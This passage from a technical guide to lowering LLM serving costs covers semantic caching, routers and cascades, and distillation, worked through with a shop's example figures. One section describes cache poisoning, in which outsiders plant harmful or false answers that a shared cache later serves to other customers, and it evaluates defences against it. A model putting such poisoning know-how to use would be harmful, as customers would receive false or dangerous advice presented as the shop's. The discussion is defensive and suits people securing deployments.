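After 24 hours, 3.3 percent of FreshCache's hits relied on a page that had changed, compared with 7.2 percent for vCache and 14.9 percent for a semantic cache with fixed expiry times. A version with a learned risk estimate reached 0.1 percent. These numbers overstate the harm, because only about a third of the changes that Mansoor and colleagues examined affected the answer. Changes that don't affect the answer may also explain why even historical facts have a half-life of only 22 days.

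The shop has an easier task than a web search assistant, because it knows when its own policies change. It can store each answer with the versions of the policies, instructions and model that produced it, and discard the answer when any of these changes. In *Many Steps into One*, a cache that handled only exact repeats and discarded answers when notified of a change returned almost no stale answers.

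This matters most after a safety correction. Suppose the assistant has been recommending a waterproofing spray, and the manufacturer recalls it. The shop updates its instructions so that the model warns customers, but customers whose question matches an old entry still get the recommendation. The same happens when a provider corrects a factual error or strengthens a model's safeguards, because a request answered from the cache never reaches the model or the provider. The shop therefore needs a way to immediately delete an answer and any other entries that give the same advice.

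### Answers planted by outsiders

If customers' questions create new cache entries, an outsider can try to plant a harmful or false answer by sending a request that produces it and that the cache will later match to an innocent question. Other customers then receive the planted answer as if it came from the shop. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier researchers demonstrated such attacks, known as cache poisoning, against commercial semantic caches.

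*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer as well as the question. When a new question matches a stored one, a model writes only the first 20 or so tokens of a new answer. The cache returns the stored answer only if its opening is similar to these tokens. Otherwise, the model answers the question in full. A small model can write the opening to reduce the cost.

In the main tests, 79 to 95 percent of planted answers reached their target without the defence, and at most 4 percent did with it. With the defence, ordinary rewordings matched 85 to 93 percent of the time, down from 95 to 100 percent. Liang and colleagues estimate that the cache keeps 73 to 97 percent of its computing savings. The defence is weaker when a planted answer is worded much like the correct one, or starts correctly and goes wrong later. In one test of answers that go wrong later, 17 percent of attempts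 succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues published a defence in September 2026 that needs no model call when a match arrives. A planted question must contain something that an ordinary rewording lacks, or the model would have answered it correctly. The defence therefore removes parts of the stored question and checks whether what remains is closer to the new question. Removing a harmless addition, such as "please answer briefly", can also bring the two questions closer, so a second check looks for signs that the removed words influenced the stored answer. The cache rejects the match only if both checks flag it.

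Zhang and colleagues tested this on about 2,400 planted entries of three kinds. They set each defence to reject about 5 percent of legitimate matches.

| Kind of planted entry | Blocked by the new defence | Blocked by LaCache | Attacks that succeed with no defence | Attacks that succeed with the new defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent rewordings | 82.0% | 39.3% | 30.0% | 0.6% |
| Added false answers | 95.6% | 36.8% | 80.2% | 2.6% |
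| Machine-optimised text | 98.2% | 100% | 91.6% | 1.4% |

LaCache does much worse here than in its own paper. Many of these planted answers are false facts in ordinary wording, which it is known to handle poorly, and Liang and colleagues' settings lost more legitimate matches. The new defence has had less outside testing. Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker who knew how it worked still succeeded 8.7 percent of the time, down from 58.7 percent without the defence.

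A simpler option is for the shop's staff to write or approve answers to the most common questions and load only those into the cache. The cache would get fewer hits, but outsiders couldn't add anything to it, and someone would have checked every stored answer for errors and personal data. Staff would still have to update the answers when policies change, and the cache could still match an approved answer to the wrong question.

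## Choosing a cheaper model for each request

A question with no suitable stored answer still needs a model, but not necessarily the large one. With prefix caching, a request costs the shop $0.0175 on the large model and $0.00175 on the small one. Sending everything to the small model would cut the monthly bill from $17,500 to $1,750, but some answers would get worse. Routers and cascades are designed to keep most of that saving by using the large model only when it would give a better answer.

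### What a router and a cascade cost

A router pays for one answer per request, while a cascade pays for two whenever it escalates. If e is the share of requests that reach the large model, the average cost of a request is

router: (1 − e) × small + e × large + the router's own running cost

cascade: small + e × large

When e is 30 percent, the router costs the shop $0.0065 a request, or $6,475 a month, plus its own running cost. The cascade costs $0.0070 a request, or $7,000 a month. The extra $525 pays for the small-model answers that the cascade discards, and customers whose requests escalate wait for two answers in a row. But the cascade's decision is based on an actual answer. If this lets it reach the same quality with 27 percent escalation, it costs no more than the router.

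A cascade stops saving money when e, the share of requests passed on to the large model, reaches 1 − small/large, which is 90 percent in the example. This limit rises with the price gap between the models. It is 75 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra, and almost 99 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2. If checking the small model's answer takes another model call, that call adds to the cost and lowers the limit.

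The two models can't share a prefix cache, so each needs enough traffic to keep its own cache from expiring. If the shop escalates 30 percent of requests, its large model still gets about seven a minute on average, which is more than enough.

### How much a better answer is worth

Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, in *Doing More with Less*, a 2026 survey of routing methods, write the choice as a rule. Pick the model with the highest

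expected quality − λ × cost

where λ sets how much quality the deployer will give up to save a dollar.

The shop can derive λ from the cost of a mistake. If quality means the chance of a right answer, and a wrong answer costs the shop $0.50 on average, then avoiding two mistakes is worth a dollar, so λ is 2. The large model costs $0.01575 more per request than the small one, so a router should pick it only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 3.15 percentage points. In a cascade, the shop has already paid for the small model's answer, so escalating adds the large model's full cost of $0.0175, and the gain has to exceed 3.5 points. If a mistake cost only $0.10, the gain from escalating would have to exceed 17.5 points.

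Nearly all research on routing measures quality by correctness, but models also differ in what they refuse.

### Which requests to escalate

Many cascades escalate the requests that the small model is most likely to get wrong, so they spend money on requests that the large model would get wrong too. Suppose a customer asks when a sold-out shoe will be back, and the prompt doesn't include the answer. Both models have a 10 percent chance of being right, so escalating gains nothing. On a complicated question about returning part of a discounted order, the small model is right 60 percent of the time and the large model 95 percent, so escalating gains 35 percentage points. A cascade that ranks requests by the small model's uncertainty would escalate the shoe question first.

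In *Signed Rescue Routing*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a router that accounts for both the benefit and the harm of escalating a request to the large model. Escalation rescues a request when the large model corrects a wrong answer, and harms it when the large model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The expected gain is the probability of a rescue minus the probability of a harm. Wang and colleagues prove that if the budget allows a fixed number of escalations and each costs the same, escalating the requests with the highest expected gain gives the highest expected accuracy. If a plan escalates one request and leaves out another with a higher expected gain, swapping the two raises expected accuracy, and repeated swaps lead to the ranking by gain.

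An experiment to test the idea used two small predictors, one for rescues and one for harms, trained on half of 5,165 multiple-choice questions and tested on the other half. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, answered 61.8 percent correctly, and the larger one, Qwen3-8B, answered 68.9 percent correctly.

| Requests ranked by | Accuracy at 25% escalation | Average accuracy over all escalation rates |
|---|---|---|
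| Chance | 63.5% | 65.3% |
| Uncertainty of the small model | 65.2% | 66.6% |
| Predicted error of the small model | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| Expected gain | 67.6% | 68.1% |

Ranking by expected gain beat the error predictor by about one point on average. Even this margin is uncertain, because some of the paper's numbers contradict each other. The paper reports that when 25 percent of questions were escalated, 69 percent of those escalations were rescues. That would be 17 percent of all questions, but only 12.4 percent could be rescued. The proof doesn't depend on these measurements, and its conclusion has some outside support. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes a router for machine translation whose developers also concluded that the large model's improvement over the small one is the best signal.

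A cascade can save less when its two models take similar amounts of computing time. In the same test, Qwen3-4B took 12.8 milliseconds per question and Qwen3-8B took 19.6, so a cascade of the two stops saving time once it sends 35 percent of questions on to the larger model. At 50 percent, the cascade was 69.4 percent accurate, slightly better than the larger model alone, but needed 15 percent more computing time.

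A deployer can collect the data for such a router by running both models on past requests and having a reviewer mark each pair of answers. Even without a router, the deployer can use the counts of rescues and harms to estimate the possible gain.

### Signals that predict the gain

When a new request arrives, nobody knows whether escalating it would help, so the application has to estimate this from something it can observe.

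Some routers learn from people's choices between two models' answers to the same question. RouteLLM, a router from 2024, used votes from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, and comparisons by an AI judge. As Moslem and Kelleher explain, RouteLLM estimates the probability that the stronger model's answer would win. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the router sends the request to the stronger model. Making the estimate takes very little computation, but the votes come from general chat and may not predict which model better answers questions about returning shoes. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) also warn that tests of such routers mostly leave out task-specific behaviour, privacy and safety, and that preference data could introduce a backdoor.

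A cascade can use the small model's confidence in its own answer to decide whether to call the larger one. The application can ask the model how sure it is, which requires extra output, or read the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, if the provider returns them. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested the second method on multiple-choice questions, measuring confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two answers. Each of its three cascades paired a model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with one of 3 to 4 billion from the same family.

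The table shows how well low confidence identified errors that the larger model would correct. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen request with such an error had lower confidence than a randomly chosen request without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Average AUC | Accuracy compared with random escalation, at 50% escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 points higher |
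| Reading comprehension | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 points higher |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.510 | 1.0 points lower to 1.1 points higher |

The larger models could have corrected the small models' answers to 15 to 18 percent of the reasoning questions, but low confidence didn't identify which ones. Even of the fifth of answers the small models were most confident in, 63 to 86 percent were wrong. Much larger models may estimate their own accuracy better, but a deployer should check this on its own task before relying on confidence.

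Hossen and colleagues also found that the cascades took 28 to 58 percent less time than using the larger model for everything when 25 percent of requests were escalated, but only 1 to 32 percent less when 50 percent were. The cost formula assumes that escalated requests are of average length, so it understates the bill when a cascade escalates unusually long ones.

Agreement among several answers is another signal. In *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) run the small model two or three times with some randomness and keep its answer if enough of the runs agree. This requires no training or access to probabilities, but it multiplies the cost of the small model. With three runs per request and 30 percent escalation, the shop would pay $0.0105 instead of $0.0070. The shop would also need a way to tell whether two differently worded replies agree, which is easy for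 a number but harder for advice about a return.

A deployer that runs the small model on its own hardware can read its activations, the numbers the model computes while it reads the prompt. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple formulas that use these activations to predict whether the model will answer correctly before it writes anything. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a router using these probes matched the best single model at up to 70 percent lower cost.

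The probes became less reliable when the model reasoned for longer. Moving GPT-OSS-20B from its low to high reasoning setting raised its accuracy from 86.6 to 92.0 percent, but the AUC of its probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried predicting success from question length, which worked much less well than the probes. A rule that sends long questions to the large model is therefore a weak substitute for a trained router, at least in mathematics.

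Some systems switch models in the middle of an answer. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEER, in which a small model begins and a large model writes the next step whenever confidence in the current step is low. STEER used 10 to 48 percent less computation than the large model alone. The abstract reports up to 20 percent higher accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, but this is a relative gain, from 8.3 to 10.0 percent of questions. With another pair of models, AIME accuracy fell from 17.5 to 15.8 percent. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, STEER matched or slightly exceeded the large model's accuracy with both pairs. The method would be awkward for a company that calls models over the internet, because at each switch the model taking over has to process the text the other has just written.

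Dong and colleagues use the large model more sparingly. When the small model seems to have failed, the application requests only the first part of the large model's answer, by limiting output tokens, and gives it to the small model as a hint. At the method's default settings, this cost 33 to 65 percent less than using the large model for everything on two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming tasks. Hints of any length tended to help in mathematics, but in programming, hints shorter than about 40 percent of the full answer did not reliably help.

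A 40-token hint would cost the shop $0.0085, because the large model still has to process the whole prompt. Including the small model's second run, an escalated request would cost about $0.0103 instead of $0.0175, and the average request $0.0048 instead of $0.0070. These figures assume that such a short hint is always enough and that the large model starts its answer immediately, since a reasoning trace could use up the 40 tokens before the answer begins.

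With any of these signals, an attacker may be able to craft inputs that make a cascade fail or cost more.

### What became of the early savings claims

Researchers most often compare later systems with RouteLLM and FrugalGPT, a cascade that Chen, Zaharia and Zou introduced in 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou promised both lower cost and better performance in their paper's title, but such claims were hard to compare because each research group chose its own models and questions. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) made comparison easier by providing over 405,000 recorded results from different models, so anyone could test a router without paying for new calls. The models and most of the questions are now too old for the results to be a good guide to current savings.

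Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *LLMRouterBench*. To compare costs, they ran 13 large models on 12,446 questions and tasks from ten sets, covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, instruction following and tool use. For each of five random splits, they trained each router on 70 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest. FrugalGPT, RouteLLM and a third system, HybridLLM, chose between GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B. The other routers could use all 13 models.

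| Method | Average accuracy | Cost of the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 for everything | 66.0% | $125.60 |
| Qwen3-235B for everything | 55.7% | $6.93 |
| HybridLLM | 57.6% | $18.65 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | $59.15 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111.26 |
| GraphRouter, set for performance | 67.8% | $150.32 |
| Avengers-Pro, a cheaper setting | 66.2% | $87.34 |
| Avengers-Pro, a more accurate setting | 68.6% | $123.62 |
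| Best choice for each question, in hindsight | 85.7% | $23.04 |

FrugalGPT halved the cost but lost six points of accuracy. Random routing would have done about as well. Sending a random 44 percent of the questions to GPT-5 and the rest to Qwen3-235B would have cost the same, with an accuracy of about 60.2 percent.

RouteLLM matched GPT-5's accuracy at 11 percent lower cost. Almost all of this saving came from one set of short factual questions, on which Qwen3-235B is cheaper and more accurate than GPT-5. On the other nine sets, RouteLLM cost about as much as GPT-5 alone. RouteLLM's accuracy is also probably overstated by about a point. On ArenaHard, one of the ten sets, a version of GraphRouter that sent nearly everything to Qwen3-235B scored 85 percent, although Qwen3-235B itself scored only 74. FrugalGPT and RouteLLM show similar unexplained jumps on that set.

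The best router was Avengers-Pro, which matched GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7 percent lower cost. It sorts the training questions into 64 groups by similarity and records each model's accuracy and cost in each group. It then sends a new question to a model that did well on similar ones. Several of the researchers behind the benchmark also developed Avengers-Pro. The 31.7 percent comes from the best of 101 settings, so a deployer that has to choose a setting in advance would probably save somewhat less.

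Li and colleagues conclude that several elaborate routers, including a commercial one run by the gateway OpenRouter, don't reliably beat simply using the best single model for every request. A second test, with 20 small models on 15 sets of questions, may explain why. Four quite different routers scored between 70.3 and 71.9 percent, compared with 68.0 percent for the best single model. Picking the best model for each set, without looking at individual questions, would have scored 73.1 percent. The routers seem to gain mostly by recognising a question's subject, such as mathematics or programming. When at most three of the 20 models could answer a question, two of the leading routers chose one of them only about a quarter of the time.

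If most of the benefit comes from recognising a request's subject, a deployer may get much of it with a short list of rules. For example, the shop could send questions about opening hours and sizes to the small model and complaints to the large one.

Researchers disagree on how many models a router should have to choose from. *RouterEval*, by Huang, Ling and colleagues, analysed more than 8,500 models and found that a capable router improves substantially as candidates are added. Li and colleagues found that the benefit of adding models levels off quickly, even for a perfect router, and that a few well-chosen models can beat a larger random collection. A deployer that must test every model before customers see its answers has good reason to start with two or three.

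### Routers with default settings

A router installed without tuning may do no routing at all. In *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, Kumar and Saminathan (2026) tested four open-source routers on 290 tasks, using the packages' default settings where these existed. The routers chose among GPT-5.4 nano (cheap), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (mid-priced) and Claude Opus 4.8 (expensive). For the general questions, the researchers used results that Hu and colleagues recorded in 2024. The table shows the share of tasks completed successfully.

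| Method | General questions | Function calls | Retail customer service | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cheap model | 30.0% | 83.3% | 54.3% | 11.0% |
| Always the mid-priced model | 68.3% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 22.0% |
| Always the expensive model | 80.0% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| RouteLLM | 30.0% | 83.3% | 54.3% | 11.0% |
| LiteLLM | 30.0% | 83.3% | 54.3% | 11.0% |
| Aurelio Semantic Router | 68.3% | 81.1% | 81.3% | 22.0% |
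| vLLM Semantic Router | 40.0% | 77.2% | 73.0% | 15.0% |

RouteLLM sent every task to the cheap model because no prompt's score crossed the default threshold, which nobody had adjusted to these models. LiteLLM did the same because it routes by cost and reliability without analysing the prompt. Aurelio compares each prompt with example phrases, but the researchers had supplied only three for each price level. It therefore rarely found a match and fell back on the mid-priced model, which happened to be a good choice.

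Only the vLLM router varied its choices much. To test whether it matched tasks to the right models, Kumar and Saminathan compared it with a random assignment that used each model equally often. The router's success rate was between 5.2 points lower and 1.9 points higher than the random assignment's, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With only 30 to 100 tasks per column, the test could have missed a benefit of a few points. It also provides little evidence of what these routers can do after careful tuning.

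The customer service column is the closest to the shop's situation. The mid-priced model did as well as the expensive one, while the cheap model failed in almost half of the sessions. Before building a router, the shop should check whether one mid-priced model is good enough for every request.

A good cascade could still improve on that. Kumar and Saminathan calculated the results of an ideal one that escalates exactly when the benchmark's grader marks an attempt as failed. It would have succeeded in 92.7 percent of the customer service sessions at $0.23 each, compared with 81.0 percent at $0.26 for the mid-priced model. It would have needed 1.6 attempts per session on average, and between 1.3 and 2.6 across the four kinds of task. A real shop has no such grader, so these figures are an upper bound. The researchers didn't test a cascade that judges answers itself.

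*LLMRouter* (2026) presents an open-source library of more than 16 routers with a common interface, which deployers can use to compare routers on their own requests. Any test should include a baseline that escalates requests to the large model at random. If the small model answers 80 percent of the shop's questions correctly and the large model 90 percent, escalating a random 30 percent gives 83 percent correct answers. A router with the same escalation rate is useful only to the extent that it exceeds 83 percent.

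### Who gets the weaker answers

Averages can hide differences in how often groups of users reach the large model. Hossen and colleagues tested for this by asking the same questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They ranked all requests together by the small model's confidence and escalated the least confident half. If confidence meant the same thing in every language, about half of the requests in each would be escalated. In the most extreme of the nine combinations of task and model family, the escalation rates of two languages differed by 30.33 percentage points.

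The researchers then gave every language an equal quota, escalating the least confident half within each language. The table shows the results averaged over all nine combinations.

| Language | Escalation rate without quotas | Accuracy without quotas | Accuracy with equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
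| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

English speakers lost the most from ranking by confidence, although their answers were still the most accurate. English had the lowest escalation rate in only five of the nine combinations, while Bangla had the lowest in three and Urdu in one. A deployer therefore can't assume, without measuring, that the loss falls on any particular group, such as speakers of less common languages.

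With equal quotas, overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the ranking without quotas in seven of the nine combinations. In the other two it differed by less than a point, once in each direction. But quotas equalise only access to the larger model, not accuracy. The accuracy gap between English and Urdu was slightly wider with quotas, because English gained from extra escalations and slightly fewer Urdu requests were escalated.

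The study covers four languages, multiple-choice questions and models far smaller than most companies would use, so the gaps may differ in size in a real assistant. The shop can still use the study's method by recording the escalation rate for each language and having reviewers check a sample of the small model's answers in each. The same check works for other groups, such as customers who write very short messages or make many spelling mistakes. If the small model gives one group wrong answers with high confidence, the overall escalation rate and the monthly bill will still look normal.

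## Training a small model on a large model's answers

A cascade still incurs the cost of the large model because the small one gets some requests wrong. Distillation trains the small model, called the student, on the answers of the large one, called the teacher, to reduce those mistakes. The shop's student would cost $0.00175 a request, the same as the small model before distillation, so the training saves money only if the student can answer requests that would otherwise go to the large model.

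### From real requests to a working student

1. Pick a narrow task, such as questions about returns, delivery and sizes. Test the untrained small model on it first, because if that model is good enough, there is no reason to train it.
2. Confirm that the teacher's terms allow distillation.
3. Sample real requests, including rare and difficult ones, and remove names, addresses and order numbers. Set some aside for testing. Keep all requests from one customer together, so that the test doesn't contain near copies of the training examples.
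4. Collect the teacher's answers, using the same instructions and policies that the student will later receive.
5. Filter the answers. Delete those that are wrong, contradict the shop's policies or have the wrong format.
6. Train the student.
7. Test it on the held-out requests. Reviewers should compare its answers with the teacher's without knowing which model wrote which.
8. Deploy it with a fallback, so that the application sends a request to the large model if it falls outside the task or if the student's output is unusable.

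Google Cloud, in *Gemini Distillation Service*, recommends at least 1,000 example requests and accepts up to 50,000. The shop collects 50,000. Each example has 6,400 tokens of input and output combined, so the student processes 960 million tokens over three passes through the data.

### What the teacher can provide

A language model generates each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then choosing one. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from its target. The target can come from the teacher's probabilities, its written answers, or its scores for text the student wrote.

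Suppose the answer so far is "You will get your refund within five", and the next word can only be one of three. The last two columns show the probabilities at a temperature of 2, which brings them closer together.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Teacher, temperature 2 | Student, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| days | 70% | 50% | 54% | 42% |
| working | 25% | 20% | 32% | 26% |
| weeks | 5% | 30% | 14% | 32% |

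Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised matching the teacher's probabilities in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), years before today's chat models. Each model computes a raw score z for every word, and the temperature T determines how the scores become probabilities:

p(word) = exp(z/T) / sum of exp(z/T) over all words

The student then minimises

loss = T² × sum over all words of p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

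The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. With natural logarithms, the loss in the example is 0.20 at a temperature of 1 and 0.34 at a temperature of 2. It would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities. A higher temperature gives unlikely words more influence, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks the alternatives. The factor T² offsets the smaller training updates that a higher temperature would otherwise cause.

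Imitation uses only the word that the teacher actually wrote:

loss = −log p_student(the teacher's word)

If the teacher wrote "days", the loss is −log 0.50, or 0.69. A single answer doesn't show how likely the other words were, but many answers together do. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives imitation as a sampled version of matching the full probabilities. In the example, the average imitation loss over many teacher answers would be 0.95, which is the earlier 0.20 plus 0.75. The student can't reduce the 0.75 because it depends only on the teacher.

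In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each word:

score = log p_teacher − log p_student

If the student writes "weeks", the score is log 0.05 − log 0.30, or −1.79, and training makes the word less likely. "Days" scores +0.34 and becomes more likely. The average score over the words the student might write is −0.32. Raising this average to zero minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which swaps the two models' roles in the original, or forward, divergence.

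Matching needs the teacher's probability for every word in the vocabulary, and on-policy distillation needs it for every word the student writes. Commercial interfaces generally return the written answer and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so a deployer that buys answers from a closed model can usually only train a student to imitate them. Matching and on-policy distillation need an open-weight teacher or a provider that runs the training itself, and they are easiest when both models divide text into the same tokens. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) pairs each student with a teacher from the same model family for this reason.

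### When the student strays from the teacher's path

Imitation trains the student to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use the student continues its own text, including its mistakes. Suppose each token has a 0.1 percent chance of being one the teacher would never write. A 400-token answer then has a 33 percent chance of containing at least one such token, and a 5,000-token reasoning trace has a chance of over 99 percent.

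Once the student makes a mistake, it faces a situation that no training example covered. If it has wrongly written that sale items can't be returned, it may go on to explain a policy that doesn't exist, because the teacher never had to correct that sentence. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that matching the teacher's full probabilities has the same weakness if the teacher wrote all the training text. On-policy distillation avoids this weakness by training the student on its own mistakes.

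Small models can still learn a lot by imitation. In January 2025 DeepSeek released small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples to imitate its reasoning model R1. According to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, the model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5 percent on AIME 2024, and the one with 14 billion scored 69.7 percent.

On-policy distillation then looked like a clear improvement. Thinking Machines, a company that sells a model-training service, cites results from the developers of Qwen3. Their model scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024 after imitation. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for correct final answers raised the score to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 hours of graphics processor time. Using on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 hours.

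In its own experiment, Thinking Machines took a student model that had reached 60 percent by imitating 400,000 answers, then raised it to 70 percent with on-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts. The company estimated that reaching 70 percent by imitation would take about 2 million answers and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The figure is 9 if somebody has already collected the teacher's answers. Both the 9 and the 30 depend on extrapolating a trend well beyond the 400,000 answers the company tested.

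Later experiments suggest that the student doesn't have to keep writing new answers during training. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary on-policy distillation, in which the student writes new answers throughout training, with a version in which the student writes all its answers before training and the teacher scores them once. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Overlap is the share of the 64 most likely next tokens that the teacher and student have in common before training.

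| Student and teacher | Overlap | Before training | Fresh answers | Fixed answers | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, from a 4B model | 62.5% | 9.0% | 26.2% | 39.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, from a 30B model | 62.5% | 18.3% | 44.9% | 57.4% | 62.1% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B, from a mathematics specialist of the same family | 89.3% | 67.1% | 74.1% | 74.1% | 74.4% |

Fixed answers gave better results for 14 of 17 pairs of models and made training up to 11.4 times as fast. When teacher and student differ a lot, the student's fresh answers tend to grow longer during training and drift into text that the teacher would not produce, where the teacher's scores are unreliable. The advantage in the first row is probably too large, because the 26.2 percent comes from another paper. When Zhao and colleagues ran both methods themselves with equal limits on answer length, the gap for that pair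 was 9.5 points. Training on fixed answers also requires a student that is already competent, and fresh answers worked better for a student that had no instruction training.

Piskorz and colleagues found less reason to avoid teacher-written text. They trained students with 1 billion parameters on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, varying the source of the text and the divergence the student minimised. The best average accuracy was 72 percent with student-written text and 73 percent with teacher-written text. Accuracy stayed between 71 and 73 percent with the forward divergence, regardless of the text's source, but ranged from 35 to 72 percent with the reverse divergence.

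Zhao and colleagues got worse results when they replaced the student's fixed answers with the teacher's. This may have been because they used the reverse divergence, the one Piskorz and colleagues found to be sensitive to the source of the text. Imitation minimises the forward divergence, so a deployer that can only buy written answers may lose little on a narrow task with short answers. On-policy training, in which students train on their own text, did help on harder versions of the arithmetic task.

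### A student for one task

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) describes training student models for software that home-care agencies use to fill shifts. For each caregiver, a model decides whether to offer the shift, and one vacancy can require 1,000 decisions. The teacher was GPT-5.4-nano, itself a small model, which made these decisions for paying customers. Wang trained two open-weight Qwen3 models on 11,621 recorded decisions, after removing rejections that named no firm conflict. The training method, LoRA, leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

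The table shows results on 880 decisions from batches that Wang kept out of training. A professional scheduler judged 192 of them without knowing which model had made each one, and Wang used these judgements to estimate accuracy on all 880.

| | Teacher | Untrained 8B model | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the recorded decisions | 72.7% | 77.4% of usable outputs | 86.3% | 91.3% |
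| Unusable outputs | 0% | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| Estimated accuracy, by the scheduler's judgement | 86.6% | 70.5% | 79.7% | 88.8% |
| Median time per decision | 7.1 s | 14.9 s | 2.6 s | 2.9 s |

The teacher's 72.7 percent comes from rerunning it on 150 of its own prompts, so its new decisions often differed from its original ones. A student trained on thousands of decisions can average out this random variation. The filter may also explain part of the gap. If Wang removed poorly justified rejections from the test cases too, the teacher could make them again when rerun, while the student was never trained on any.

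When the 8B student's decision differed from the recorded one, the scheduler preferred the student's in 48 of 77 cases. But the student approved 27.3 percent of the caregivers whom the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9 percent for the teacher. The student's rate of wrong approvals had looked about the same as the teacher's when measured against the teacher's records. Testing a student only for agreement with its teacher can therefore miss an increase in wrong approvals.

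Wang puts the student's cost at $0.19 to $0.38 per 1,000 decisions, compared with $1.90 to $7.70 for the teacher, depending on how much of the prompt is cached. The student's figure assumes a graphics processor that is always in use. The student had not yet replaced the teacher in the live product, and all the human judgements come from one scheduler.

Other evidence favours small models for narrow work. *Exstill* (2026) cites an 8-billion-parameter model, trained to choose among more than 10,000 software tools, that beat a 402-billion-parameter model on a test of tool use. It also cites a 2025 estimate by Belcak and colleagues that small models could handle 40 to 70 percent of the large-model calls in three open-source agent systems.

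### Who sells distillation as a service

A hosted service collects the teacher's answers and trains the student, so the deployer mainly has to supply requests. The choice of teachers is limited.

Google opened a distillation service for its Gemini models on May 8, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Customers have to apply for access, which initially lasts 30 days. At launch, the teacher was Gemini 3.1 Pro and the student was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google Cloud (2026) had already scheduled Gemini 2.5 Flash for retirement on October 16, so the first students were due to last about five months. Because Google runs both models, it can also train the student on the teacher's full reasoning traces, which are more informative than final answers alone. Requests can have up to 8,000 input tokens, enough for the shop's 6,000, but the service doesn't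 support tool calls, which rules out many agents.

For open-weight models, Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists GLM 5.2 as the teacher and Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters as students. Customers pay for the teacher's answers and for the training tokens, and they can download the finished student and run it elsewhere. Google warns that the gains are smaller if the student is already close to the teacher, or if the task is looking up short facts. Many of the shop's questions are short factual lookups.

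Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers distillation among its own Nova models and among Meta's Llama models. AWS's *Prerequisites for model distillation* lists distillation of Anthropic's models as unavailable, with no confirmed return date, but the product page, *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation*, still names a Claude model as a teacher. The product page also advertises students that are up to 75 percent cheaper than the original models and lose less than 2 percent accuracy on tasks such as answering questions from retrieved documents, but it gives no details of the tests.

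OpenAI is shutting down its fine-tuning service in stages and has already closed it to new customers. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers without recent use lost access in July 2026, and the rest can't start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. Google, however, made ordinary fine-tuning available for Gemini 3.8 Flash in November 2026. A deployer could use it to train that model on answers it has collected from a teacher model, if the teacher's terms allow that.

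### When the training pays for itself

Let the project's fixed costs be $31,500. The 50,000 teacher answers account for $2,000 of this, at $0.04 each, and the other $29,500 covers training, filtering, testing and staff time. The number of calls needed to recover the money is

fixed costs / (current cost per request − student's cost per request)

The student model saves $0.01575 per request compared with sending every request to the large model at $0.0175, so it pays for itself after 2,000,000 requests, or two months at a million requests a month. It saves $0.00525 per request compared with a cascade at $0.0070, so it pays for itself after 6,000,000 requests, or six months. The cascade is the right comparison if the company already has one or could easily build one.

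The next table shows how the result changes if the student passes 10 percent of requests to the large model, or if the large model's price halves on the day the student is ready.

| Current arrangement | Base case | 10% of requests go to the large model | Large model's price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model for everything | 2,000,000 calls | 2,250,000 calls | 4,500,000 calls |
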